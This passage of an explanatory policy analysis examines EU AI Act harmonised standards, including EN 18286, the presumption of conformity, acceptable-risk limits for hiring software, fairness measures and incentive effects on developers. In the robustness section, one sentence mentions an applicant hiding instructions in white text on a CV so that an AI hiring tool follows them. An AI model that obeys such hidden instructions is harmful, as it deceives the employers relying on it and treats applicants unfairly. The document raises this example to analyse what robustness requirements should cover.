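Leaving these out has little effect on most providers, since they are largely permissions. The bigger uncertainty is still Article 40(1), whose literal wording covers Section 2 but not Article 17, which is in Section 3. Article 11 is in Section 2, so on the strictest reading authorities would presume that a provider wrote its technical file on time, but not that it has a proper quality management system, which is the purpose of the standard.

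The wording of Article 40(1) creates a second difficulty. As the European Commission summarised it in the 2025 standardisation request, the article gives the presumption to "high-risk AI systems" that conform to a standard. But EN 18286 sets requirements for organisations, such as rules about job descriptions, and it is hard to see how an AI system could conform to those.

EU legislators avoided this problem in the Medical Device Regulation. Article 8 gives a presumption of conformity to devices that follow harmonised standards and extends it to manufacturers' duties, explicitly including quality management systems. The AI Act has no such extension. A court could read the omission as deliberate, but an oversight seems more likely because the Commission had requested a standard for Article 17 before the Act was final.

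The July 2026 addition to Article 40(2) mentions both sections, but it helps a hiring firm only indirectly because the passage doesn't cover the firm's software. Recital 2 of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), offers a little more support. It describes standards as helping providers comply with "their obligations", and the Act sets out providers' obligations in Section 3.

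If a court adopted the strict reading, most providers that follow EN 18286 would still have the procedures and records that Article 17 requires, and could show them to an authority. They would just have to argue that these were good enough.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission explained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, why it rejected ISO/IEC 42001. It said the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in how they understand "risk" and in what the management system is for.

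ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means uncertainty about whether the organisation will achieve its objectives. The effect can be positive. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm means damage to people's health, interference with their rights, or damage to property or the environment.

Suppose a hiring tool ranks 200,000 applicants a year and places 8,000 of them lower because they took parental leave. Hardly any of the 8,000 will find out. The firm's managers expect one lawsuit every ten years at a cost of €100,000, or €10,000 a year on average, and retraining the model would cost €150,000. Measured against the firm's objectives, this is a small risk that managers might well accept. But the tool is already harming thousands of applicants a year, and most will never get back the jobs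 they missed. In the draft of EN 18286, severity depended partly on how many people were affected and how hard the harm was to undo.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect society and individuals, including the applicants. But the organisation sets its own criteria for which risks to accept, and can leave out controls from the standard's list if it justifies the decision. That flexibility suits a voluntary standard for organisations of every kind, but it fits badly with a law that sets the same requirements for every provider of a high-risk system.

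The second reason is that the two standards have different aims. According to Naderi and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 assesses whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 assesses whether its quality management system keeps each AI system in line with the Act. A company with 40 AI products could have sound governance overall and still have one product that breaks the law. Under EN 18286, it would need separate evidence for each covered product.

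ISO/IEC 42001 also lacks some of the draft EN 18286's requirements altogether. Modulos compared the two and found no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001 for the compliance strategy, post-market monitoring, serious incident reporting, the rules on suppliers or the procedures for managing changes. Modulos has a commercial interest because it sells AI governance software, but Naderi and colleagues reached a similar result on the first three.

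A firm that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of that work for EN 18286. Naderi and colleagues rated the overlap between the two standards as high for management responsibility, planning, support, documentation and internal review. Most of the extra work is producing records for individual systems, such as specifications, test results and monitoring plans.

### Good procedures, bad software

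A firm can follow EN 18286 and still sell biased software. Suppose it writes a procedure for testing how parental leave affects an applicant's ranking. It decides to tolerate a fall of up to 15 places in a list of 100, measures a fall of 12, files the result and releases the product. This process would count as effective under the CEN draft, which defined effectiveness as how far an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results.

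An auditor could still object to the limit of 15 places. The draft required providers to run the quality management system to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and a limit that lets the software penalise parents hardly does that. But EN 18286 gives no better number, so the objection would rest on the auditor's professional judgement against the provider's.

The firm gains little legal protection for the software itself. It has no presumption of conformity with Article 10, so an authority can examine the bias without having to rebut one. The firm's own records would also show the authority the decision to tolerate 15 places.

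The greater danger is that buyers misunderstand what the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* told consumers to expect "stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI". That may be true, but only if better procedures lead to better systems. An employer who sees a supplier's EN 18286 certificate could easily assume that somebody has tested the software for discrimination, when an auditor may only have checked that the supplier has a procedure for such tests.

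Certification companies can add to the confusion. In its slides, BSI presented certification as one possible route to the presumption of conformity, although a provider gets the presumption by following the standard and needs no certificate. On a slide promoting its own testing service, BSI also claimed that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system would need a third-party conformity assessment. That is wrong for hiring tools, whose providers do the assessment themselves.

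EN 18286 is about organisations because it supports Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Any standard that does this has to deal with how firms work, so it would be unfair to criticise EN 18286 for it. The Commission accepted this focus even though its usual checklist for harmonised standards discourages requirements on a firm's competence or resources.

Legislators also had a good reason to include Article 17, because a test before sale shows only how a system performs at that moment. A hiring tool could pass every test in January and become much less accurate by summer because applicants have started writing CVs with a new AI model. No accuracy requirement applied at the time of sale would detect the decline, but a provider that monitors its product and follows up on complaints has a fair chance of noticing it.

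The other reply is that standards for the systems themselves are on the way. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks, with others to follow on risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The compliance strategy can include them. Once the Commission cites a data standard, the hiring firm can replace its own bias test with the one in the standard. The firm could then check its limit of 15 places against an outside benchmark, if the drafters agree on one.

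## Can a technical standard say how much risk is acceptable?

Standards for physical products often set a limit on risk, but the draft risk management standard for the AI Act requires each provider to set its own. Two firms selling the same hiring tool could therefore tolerate very different numbers of wrongly rejected applicants and both follow the standard. The draft sets no limit partly because it is hard to test AI systems in a way that produces a stable number. Setting a limit on discrimination is also a political and legal decision, and several of the experts drafting the standards doubt that they have the right to make it.

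### What Article 9 leaves open

Article 9 sets the order in which a provider must reduce the risks it has identified. The provider first removes or reduces risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It then adds safeguards against the risks that remain, and gives the system's users information and, where appropriate, training. The risk left after these steps, called the residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable".

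The article doesn't specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable, or set an acceptable level. The judgement covers each hazard separately and the system as a whole. Suppose three faults in a hiring tool each cause it to reject 2% of qualified applicants. A firm might accept each fault on its own. But if the faults affect different people, the tool rejects 6% of qualified applicants in total, and the firm must also decide whether that is acceptable.

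The words "technically feasible" don't settle the acceptable level of risk either. More data or another round of training would often reduce the tool's errors a little further, so on a literal reading the firm could hardly ever stop. If it may stop once further improvement becomes unreasonably expensive, somebody has to decide how much expense is reasonable.

Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are set before testing and suit the system's purpose. It doesn't specify who chooses the thresholds or how strict they must be.

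### What the draft standards contain

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the public-enquiry draft of prEN 18228, has the provider judge whether a risk is acceptable, using its own criteria. The draft requires those criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". That wording comes almost unchanged from ISO 14971, the established risk management standard for medical devices.

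The draft has separate processes for setting the criteria for individual risks and overall risk, and makes management responsible for the policy behind those criteria. One annex covers evidence for the criteria, and another covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Both annexes are informative, so a firm could ignore their advice and still conform.

Some of the definitions are demanding. Harm includes interference with a fundamental right even if the person loses nothing and never finds out. Acceptable risk is the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A firm can measure how often its software rejects qualified applicants, but it has no comparable way to measure society's values. A survey of employers and a meeting with trade unions would probably suggest different limits.

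The lack of a limit is unlikely to stop the Commission from citing the standard. EN ISO 14971 is already a harmonised standard under the EU's medical device rules (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025, *Navigating the EU AI Act*). However, a notified body examines the riskier medical devices before sale, whereas a hiring tool's provider would set the limit and check its own compliance with it.

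The text of the risk management standard could still change. The enquiry began in May 2026, and the German comment period ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). EN 18286 initially failed to win enough votes at the same stage and attracted 1,288 comments, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The risk management standard is planned for publication on 30 March 2027, a month after the Commission's request expires.

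The other drafts also seem to leave the important limits to providers, as far as their published scopes show:

- **Accuracy and robustness.** These subjects originally shared prEN 18229-2. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* described high-level requirements together with a method for adapting them to particular domains. JTC 21 has since divided the work differently. The number prEN 18229-2 now belongs to a draft on transparency, though DIN still lists it under the old title. Accuracy has its own draft, prEN 18229-4, which DIN's project listing dates from August 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as "not specific to any particular sector", and a standard that covers both hiring tools and tumour detection can hardly contain one error limit for both.
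- **Bias.** The scope of prEN 18283 includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification, in CEN's wording. A firm that never listed parental leave as a source of unwanted bias might argue that it didn't have to test for it. The argument would be weak, because the scope isn't limited to unwanted bias of this kind, and the duty in Article 10 to look for discriminatory bias applies anyway.
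- **Cybersecurity.** The scope of prEN 18282 covers solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". CEN took that phrase from Article 15 of the Act, so the scope is no more precise than the law.
- **Datasets.** The drafters of prEN 18284 have to deal with the words "sufficiently representative". They could make progress without deciding how much error is acceptable. If a tool wrongly rejects about 10% of qualified applicants returning from parental leave, a test on 50 of them has a margin of error of roughly 8 percentage points either way. With 2,000 people the margin falls to about 1.3 points. A standard could specify the largest permissible margin and leave the error rate itself open.

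### Procedures and limits

A process requirement specifies what a firm has to do, such as "set a limit on wrongly rejected applicants, justify it and test against it". A performance requirement specifies a result the product must achieve, such as "wrongly reject no more than 2 in 100 qualified applicants". An assessor can check the first by reading the firm's file, but somebody has to test the software to check the second.

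Zanon Diaz and colleagues describe a performance test used in manufacturing high-risk medical devices such as pacemakers and heart valves. Software inspects the devices for defects. The manufacturer has to show that the software misses very few, and for high-risk inspections typically wants 95% confidence that it catches at least 99% of them.

They can calculate how many defective items to test. If the software catches a share *R* of defects, its chance of catching *n* in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times. The manufacturer chooses *n* so that software with a catch rate of only 99% would have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

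*n* = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To pass this version of the test, the software therefore has to inspect 299 defective items without missing any. For the looser requirement of no more than 2 misses in 100, the same calculation gives 149 items.

These percentages come from industry practice and do not appear in the AI Act. Once a manufacturer has adopted them, though, software that misses a defect fails even with a well-written justification.

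The test works only if people agree on what a defect is. To run it on a hiring tool, a firm would need 149 applicants known to be qualified. The obvious evidence is recruiters' past choices, but if those recruiters undervalued people who had taken parental leave, the test would count their mistakes as correct answers.

### Two firms with the same tool

Suppose Firm C and Firm D license identical software for screening job applications, and each sells it under its own name. Both follow a final version of the risk management standard that, like the draft, requires objective criteria but sets no limit. They test the software on the same applications, and the same independent experts decide who was qualified.

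| | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set before the test | Reject at most 10% of qualified applicants | Reject at most 4% of qualified applicants |
| Justification | Human recruiters wrongly rejected 12% in the firm's own study | A competing product achieved 4%, and applicants' groups objected to anything higher |
| First test result | 6% | 6% |
| Decision | Sell the software | Retrain it, then sell it with an error rate of 3.8% |
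| Qualified people rejected per 100,000 | 6,000 | 3,800 |

Both firms set a measurable limit in advance, gave reasons and recorded the result, as a process clause requires. A performance clause with a 5% limit would have kept Firm C's version off the market until it improved.

Applicants may be better off with Firm C's software if it really does make half as many mistakes as recruiters. Firm D's argument is also reasonable, and the standard gives an assessor no basis for preferring one limit to the other.

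The process clause would still catch a firm that tested first and then picked a limit just above the result, or one that had no reasons for its choice. It also gives a market surveillance authority a written number to challenge. But if the Commission cited the standard as fully covering this part of Article 9, the authority would have to start by presuming that both firms comply.

Neither limit covers how errors are distributed. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 qualified applicants are returning from parental leave, and Firm C's software rejects 20% of them. That accounts for 1,000 of the 6,000 mistakes. The error rate for everyone else is about 5%, so the overall average of 6% looks harmless.

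### Why the number is hard to fix

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why AI is difficult to standardise. Bisconti has a role in drafting the trustworthiness framework, and so knows the problem first-hand but has some interest in presenting it as solvable.

Setting a limit on risk is difficult partly because the same system can give different outputs for the same input. A hiring tool built on a language model might rank a CV eighth in the morning and fifteenth in the afternoon. Engineers can reduce this variation by fixing the random settings and software versions, but hardware and load still change when the tool is in use. Bisconti and Galisai therefore want standards to require repeated tests and a report of how much the results vary. A limit would then need a rule for borderline cases. If the limit were 5% and five runs gave error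 rates between 4.1% and 5.6%, the standard would have to specify whether the average or the worst run counts.

Benchmarks, the shared tests developers use to compare systems, are another weak point. According to Bisconti and Galisai, systems can often score well on them by recognising superficial patterns, and a small change in the data can greatly reduce their performance. A tool might do very well on a benchmark of neatly formatted CVs from large companies and badly on applications from people who have mostly worked for small ones.

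Which errors are tolerable also depends on where people use the system. Bisconti and Galisai note that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Even two employers with the same hiring tool can create different risks. A bad ranking causes some delay if a recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking only to decide the order, but it makes people miss out on the job if the recruiter reads only the top 20 of 500.

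Providers keep updating their systems after sale, and repeating the full test each time could be too expensive. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards should distinguish what providers can monitor continuously from what they must test periodically, and define which changes require a new formal assessment.

Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, go further and call numerical performance standards for AI "nearly impossible" to establish today, because AI systems are probabilistic. This seems too pessimistic, because the test with 299 defective items was designed for uncertain results, and Zanon Diaz and colleagues apply it to deep learning. However, they consider only models that nobody retrains after release, which avoids the problem of updates, and only one narrow task, so the differences between uses hardly arise. Those differences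 are probably the bigger obstacle for a standard that has to cover every high-risk system.

### Robust against what?

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of robustness, which roughly means that a system keeps working when conditions are not ideal. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows how little this requirement specifies. One could call a model robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output, but somebody still has to decide which input changes count as small and how much the output may change.

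They divide the question in two. "Robustness of what" is about which aspect of performance must stay stable. A video filter for children should above all block harmful videos, even if it also blocks some harmless ones. A shop that uses AI to detect shoplifters might accept more false alarms to catch most thieves. "Robustness to what" is about which disturbances the system must withstand. Some are deliberate manipulations, while others arise naturally, such as a blurred image or a different patient population.

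The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. For a hiring tool, natural disturbances include spelling mistakes, unusual CV layouts and foreign job titles. An applicant might also try to manipulate the tool deliberately by hiding instructions to it in white text on a white page. A tool could handle every spelling mistake correctly and still follow the hidden instructions.

Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. Both studies used the same broad type of network and measured how well it separated positive from negative cases before and after a disturbance. In the first, researchers trained a model to recognise kidney cancer in tissue images and attacked it with six kinds of manipulation, each at three strengths. In the second, researchers trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital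 in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on X-rays from the United States.

The comparison shows that "robustness" can mean very different tests even for similar systems. It is weaker evidence that the two systems need different tests, because a kidney cancer model can also fail on patients from another country. A hospital would presumably want to know about both problems before buying either product.

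In its 2023 request, the Commission recognised that standards could not cover every purpose and asked for at least a range of technical options and guidance on choosing between them. Tamponi and colleagues found that the planned standards did not offer this much detail. They thought ISO/IEC 24029-3, a forthcoming international standard, looked promising but doubted that it would be enough. The draft of that standard, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, covers only statistical methods for neural networks, which supports their doubts.

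The proposed solution would start with general standards for shared principles and terms. Domain-specific standards would then list the disturbances that matter in fields such as medicine and hiring, and an online repository would collect suitable tests. The standards bodies would maintain the repository, and providers could propose new methods without waiting years for a revised standard. The drawback is that new entries would only be informative, so a provider would get no presumption of conformity for using an up-to-date test from the repository.

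Some national authorities have started to fill the gap. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has published a non-binding robustness guide for use until the harmonised standards are ready. The guide refers readers to prEN 18229-2, but that number now belongs to the transparency draft.

### General standards with sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai also propose two layers, and they are more explicit about where numerical limits should go. General standards would define how to test a system and what evidence to keep, but contain no sector-specific limits. A shorter document for each sector, which they call a profile, would set those limits.

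A general robustness standard might describe how to test whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A profile for AI that helps doctors decide which patients to see first would specify the minimum share of sick patients it must identify and the minimum share of healthy ones it must clear. It could also require the confidence estimates to be accurate across demographic groups. A profile for rail transport could use the same tests with different limits.

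This would deal with much of the problem of context and let laboratories reuse their methods across sectors. Where nobody yet knows the right limit, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages and monitoring for early signs of harm.

The plan is most convincing in sectors that already have some agreement about acceptable performance. Medicine has established ways of assessing new technologies, which a profile could adopt. Hiring has much less to build on. Whoever writes a hiring profile would have to choose between Firm C's 10%, Firm D's 4% and some other figure, and would face the same disagreement that the general standard had avoided. The profiles would also take time to write, and JTC 21 is already far behind schedule on the general standards.

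### Who has the right to choose?

A limit on rejected applicants is partly a decision about fairness, and many people doubt that engineers in a private standards body should make it. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a paper for the British research organisation the Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with a small number of experts involved in JTC 21. The experts spoke before the Act was final, but the risk management draft closely matches what they predicted.

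Ansgar Koene, who represented the British standards body, said the experts "dance around" terms such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define them. James Davenport, another British representative, gave the example of hiring software. No EU or UK law specifies whether a shortlist should contain equal numbers of men and women, match their shares of the applicants, or follow some other pattern. He thought it unreasonable for policymakers to leave that question open and expect standards bodies to answer it.

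David Filip, who also takes part in JTC 21's work, said that a technical committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much privacy a worker should give up to avoid an injury.

EU doctrine supports these experts. As Galvagna explains, EU institutions treat the maximum permissible exposure to a hazard as a political choice that belongs in legislation. The EU law on recreational boats, for example, sets noise limits in decibels, but the AI Act has no equivalent for accuracy or bias.

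Fairness is particularly hard to express as one number. Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in the first group and 30 in the second are qualified. A tool that makes no errors shortlists exactly those 80 people, so it selects 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. To select 40 from each, it would have to reject 10 qualified people from the first group and accept 10 unqualified people from the second. No tool can achieve both equal selection rates and zero errors unless the groups contain equal shares of qualified applicants.

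*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) describes how developers can exploit conflicts between fairness measures by choosing whichever one makes their system look fair. A standard that prescribed one measure would prevent this, but that measure might be wrong for many cases. EU discrimination law sets no fixed percentage for how much a rule may disadvantage a group. A neutral rule that disadvantages one group can be lawful if it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate means. In employment, that depends on the job and the employer's reasons.

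Gornet and Maxwell conclude that a standard should never specify which definition of fairness to use or how much unfairness to tolerate. They compare a fairness limit to a permitted level of discrimination, and warn that firms could use it to claim their systems were "fair enough". They want standards to define the available measures and leave the decision to regulators and judges. For this they draw on Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, who argued in 2024 that standards should avoid "hard normative questions" and ensure "ethical disclosure by default". Providers would publish meaningful information about their systems, and others would judge whether the systems respect people's rights.

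Workers' representatives don't necessarily want JTC 21 to choose either. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, told Galvagna that "nobody wants standards to replace law and policy". He worried that uniform rules could leave some workers worse off. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU institutions, similarly insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must not regulate workers' rights.

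### What happens if the committee doesn't choose

The legitimacy objection is a persuasive argument against letting JTC 21 set a limit on discrimination, but a much less persuasive one for a standard without limits, because legislators left the question open and somebody has to answer it before the software goes on sale. As Davenport put it, "no answer is not good enough for a computer programme". If the standard sets no limit, Firm C and Firm D each choose their own, and a company selling hiring software has even less democratic legitimacy than a standards committee. Galvagna accepts that without standards these decisions generally fall to individual companies.

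Judges and regulators can correct a bad choice later, as Gornet and Maxwell intend. But they can only act on cases they hear about, and applicants whom the software wrongly rejects will rarely know it. By the time a court decides that Firm C's limit was too high, the tool may have rejected tens of thousands of qualified people.

Disclosure would help if it were specific enough. A standard could require every provider of a hiring tool to report the share of qualified applicants it rejects, overall and for each major group, measured in the same way and with a margin of error. JTC 21 wouldn't have to decide what is acceptable, but an employer comparing Firm C with Firm D would see rejection rates of 6% and 3.8%, and might also see the 20% rate for people returning from parental leave. The employer would still have to care about these errors, which mostly harm applicants.

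Technical and political choices are also harder to separate than the objection suggests. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, told Galvagna about an international standard on the maximum surface temperature of household appliances. ANEC had evidence from burns specialists that existing temperatures were unsafe, but industry representatives preferred to keep them, she believed because safer materials cost more. If her account is right, the committee was already deciding how many burns were worth preventing when it set what looked like an ordinary engineering figure.

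The Commission could set limits itself through common specifications, which the Act allows under certain conditions when harmonised standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. A specification for hiring tools could set a maximum error rate and a maximum gap between groups. The Commission would still have to solve the measurement problems and avoid implying that any discrimination below the limit is lawful. But unlike JTC 21 and the makers of hiring software, it is accountable to the European Parliament.

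## Does the presumption push developers toward legal defensibility instead of lower risk?

It can, mainly at firms that bear little of the harm their software causes. Once such a firm has done what a cited standard requires, it has little legal reason to pay for other safety work. A firm that bears more of the harm may do more safety work than before if the standard makes compliance cheaper. Nobody has measured which effect is larger. The Commission cited the first AI Act standard on 14 October 2026, so nobody could observe how developers behave under one before then.

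Legal defensibility means how well a firm can show an authority or a court that it did what the law required, whether or not harm decreased. Work that makes a firm easier to defend often reduces harm too. For example, a firm that tests its hiring software for bias gets a better product and a test report. The two goals conflict when the firm has to choose between improving the report and looking for problems that the report doesn't cover.

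### A budget with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Firm E and Firm F sell similar hiring software, and each has up to €800,000 a year for compliance and safety. They can spend it on work the standard requires (*x*), such as keeping records and running specified bias tests, or on safety work it doesn't specify (*y*), such as interviewing rejected applicants to look for unexpected faults. Any money left over goes into new features.

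A penalty would cost either firm €5 million in fines and lost sales. With no compliance or safety work, the chance of a penalty is 60%. Before there is a standard, an authority has to look at everything the firm did, so both kinds of work reduce that chance. Each €100,000 of *x* lowers the chance by 8 percentage points, up to a limit of €500,000. Each €100,000 of *y* lowers it by 3 points, which saves the firm an expected €150,000.

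The work in *y* also prevents harm to applicants. The first €100,000 spent on it prevents €500,000 of harm, the next €100,000 prevents €400,000, and so on down. The firms differ only in the share of that harm they bear as a cost. Firm E bears 10%, through the occasional lost customer. Firm F bears 60%, because it has promised to cover its customers' losses from discrimination claims.

Without a standard, both firms do best by spending €500,000 on *x* and €300,000 on *y*, which cuts the chance of a penalty to 11%.

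Once the Commission cites a standard, a firm that follows it has a 5% chance of a penalty, whatever it spends on *y*. Spending on *y* no longer has a legal benefit, so each firm considers only its own share of the harm. Firm E bears €50,000 of the first €500,000 of harm, so it would lose money by spending €100,000 to prevent it. Firm F bears €300,000, so it still spends the €100,000.

| Situation (invented figures) | *x*, both firms | *y*, Firm E (bears 10%) | *y*, Firm F (bears 60%) |
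|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | €500,000 | €300,000 | €300,000 |
| Standard that costs €300,000 to follow | €300,000 | €0 | €400,000 |
| Standard that costs €600,000 to follow | €600,000 | €0 | €200,000 |

The cheaper standard frees €200,000, because shared methods replace legal opinions and tests that each firm had to design for itself. Firm F puts half of this into *y*. Firm E drops *y* and spends €500,000 on new features. Under the more expensive standard, Firm F would still like to spend €400,000 on *y* but has only €200,000 left.

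The general rule is short. Let *s* be the firm's share of the harm, *h* the harm that the next euro of *y* prevents, *L* the loss from a penalty, and *d* the amount by which that euro lowers the probability of one. Without a standard, the euro pays for itself if

*s* × *h* + *L* × *d* > 1

With the standard, *d* is zero, so the condition becomes *s* × *h* > 1. In the example, the third €100,000 of *y* prevents €3 of harm per euro, so a firm keeps spending €300,000 only if it bears more than a third of the harm and can still afford it.

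Providers of real hiring tools are probably closer to Firm E. Rejected applicants seldom find out that software lowered their score, and EU product liability law doesn't cover discrimination alone. The maker of an insulin pump is closer to Firm F, since injured patients can claim compensation even if the pump met every standard.

### Does extra safety work stop paying?

Firm E gives up *y* because the example assumes that *y* no longer affects the chance of a penalty. That assumption is too strong for the AI Act. Interviews with rejected applicants can reveal a fault before it leads to complaints and an investigation. The presumption also covers only the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can order a provider to remove a serious risk even if the system complies with the Act.

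A fairly small remaining effect would change Firm E's decision. Suppose each €100,000 of *y* still cut the chance of a penalty by 1.5 percentage points, half as much as before. That would be worth €75,000 to the firm. Including the firm's share of the avoided harm, the first three payments of €100,000 would be worth €125,000, €115,000 and €105,000. With the cheaper standard, Firm E would go back to spending €300,000 on *y*.

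The remaining legal risk will depend on how authorities treat the choices that standards leave to providers. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) predicts that enforcement agencies will ultimately judge providers' choices about accuracy. A provider that picks a poor measure of accuracy could then still face legal consequences. This risk gives providers a reason to pick a good measure, but also a reason to have lawyers write a convincing justification for a poor one.

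Some safety work brings less legal benefit than following a standard. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, and could study a risk that no standard covers. But *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that standards offer a direct route to compliance, unlike taking part in a sandbox. A firm with enough staff for only one of these therefore has a clear reason to choose the standard.

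The boundary between *x* and *y* is also less clear in practice than in the example. The draft risk management standard requires a provider to identify risks itself, so the interviews with rejected applicants could count as part of *x*. But a provider could instead draw up its list of risks in one afternoon meeting. The file would contain a list either way, and an assessor might not be able to tell how much work went into it. For a standard made up mostly of procedures, the bigger problem is therefore that a file is poor evidence of how well the firm did the work, rather than that the standard fails to name some safety work.

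### What multitask theory adds

Economists have studied the same problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how to pay someone whose job has several parts when only some of them are easy to measure. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

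In the model, an employer wants several things done, and a worker decides how to divide their effort among them. Suppose a school can measure only the teaching of basic skills. Whether it should reward test scores depends on whether this expression is positive:

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the benefit of a little more measured work, and *B*₂ is the benefit of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work, and it comes from the worker's cost of effort. The full formula divides the expression by a term that grows with measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk, which makes the best reward smaller but doesn't change whether it is above zero.

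Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth 10 and an hour on creative thinking is worth 20. If teachers drop 18 minutes of creative work for each extra hour on basic skills, the net value of that hour is 10 − 20 × 0.3 = 4, and the school should reward test scores. If they drop 36 minutes, the net value is 10 − 20 × 0.6 = −2, and rewarding test scores does more harm than good.

The fraction can also be negative, because doing one task may make the other easier, and this could well happen in AI development. If a standard required a hiring firm to collect data on applicants returning from parental leave, its researchers could use the same data to look for problems the standard doesn't mention, in which case the reward for *x* would increase *y*.

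Sometimes it is best not to offer a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder pays attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, and the builder will do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee, the owner should not pay extra for punctuality, because that would only draw effort away from the details.

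The presumption of conformity works like such a bonus, since firms earn it with work that an assessor can check. The EU has much less freedom to adjust the size of this legal reward than an employer, who can set a bonus at any level. But it could make more of the safety work measurable, for example by adding shared tests to the standards.

Firms can also address this problem by dividing the work. In the model, an employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could similarly have one team for compliance and another for open-ended safety testing, each with its own budget. An upcoming audit would then be less likely to take up the testers' time, although managers could still cut the testers' budget.

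The theory is mainly mathematical, but Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite employment evidence that fits it. In the electronic components industry, the difficulty of measuring each person's sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent representatives. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. This is good evidence that measurement affects how companies reward people, but only indirect evidence about product standards, because a regulator doesn't employ the firms it regulates and most firms have their own reasons to avoid harming people.

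### When courts accept procedures as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how companies responded to vague US laws against discrimination at work. They created anti-discrimination policies, grievance procedures and compliance offices. Her theory of "legal endogeneity" holds that companies thereby helped to define what the law required, because lawyers and judges gradually came to treat these structures as signs of compliance, even when nobody had checked whether they worked.

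In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of these structures that an employer had not discriminated. This was most likely when the employees suing had little power, and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives.

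*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) describes a later example from 2000, *Leopold v. Baccarat*, in which an employee claimed that her supervisor had harassed her. The employer's complaints procedure required her to report the harassment to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and didn't promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged both objections but ruled for the employer, stating that "any reasonable policy will do."

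Krieger and colleagues also examined who won in the 1,024 opinions, controlling for factors such as the judge's politics, the type of claim and the year. Each time a judge relied on a structure without examining whether it was adequate, the employee's odds of winning at least part of the case fell by about two-thirds. The odds fell only slightly more, by about 70%, when a judge examined a structure and found it adequate. An employee who otherwise had an even chance would therefore have had a chance of about 25% if the judge accepted the structure unexamined, and 23% if the judge examined and approved it.

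Judges may sometimes have decided for the employer first and mentioned the policy afterwards as justification. Krieger and colleagues say they can't rule this out because they had only the written opinions. They doubt it is the whole explanation, because the pattern also appeared when they compared opinions by the same judge, and was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

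The parallel with the AI Act is close in some ways, since a rejected job applicant has little clout and it is hard to observe whether a firm judged a risk sensibly. The presumption also goes further than the American judges did, because it obliges authorities to start by accepting a firm's compliance. But the Commission assesses a standard before citing it, whereas nobody had officially assessed the American companies' policies before judges began relying on them. This assessment helps with inadequate standards, though not when a firm follows a good standard badly, as an employer might with a sensible complaints procedure that its staff are afraid to use.

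The court opinions also can't show directly that companies did less to prevent discrimination because judges accepted their policies. That claim depends on other research into what companies did, such as a 2006 study by Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly that Krieger and colleagues cite. The study found that diversity training and networking programmes did little for women and minorities, but plans that held a company to specific hiring and promotion goals increased the number of female and minority managers. If AI standards work similarly, a clause that commits a hiring firm to a measured result should do more for applicants than one that requires a signed policy.

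### The case for standards as a floor

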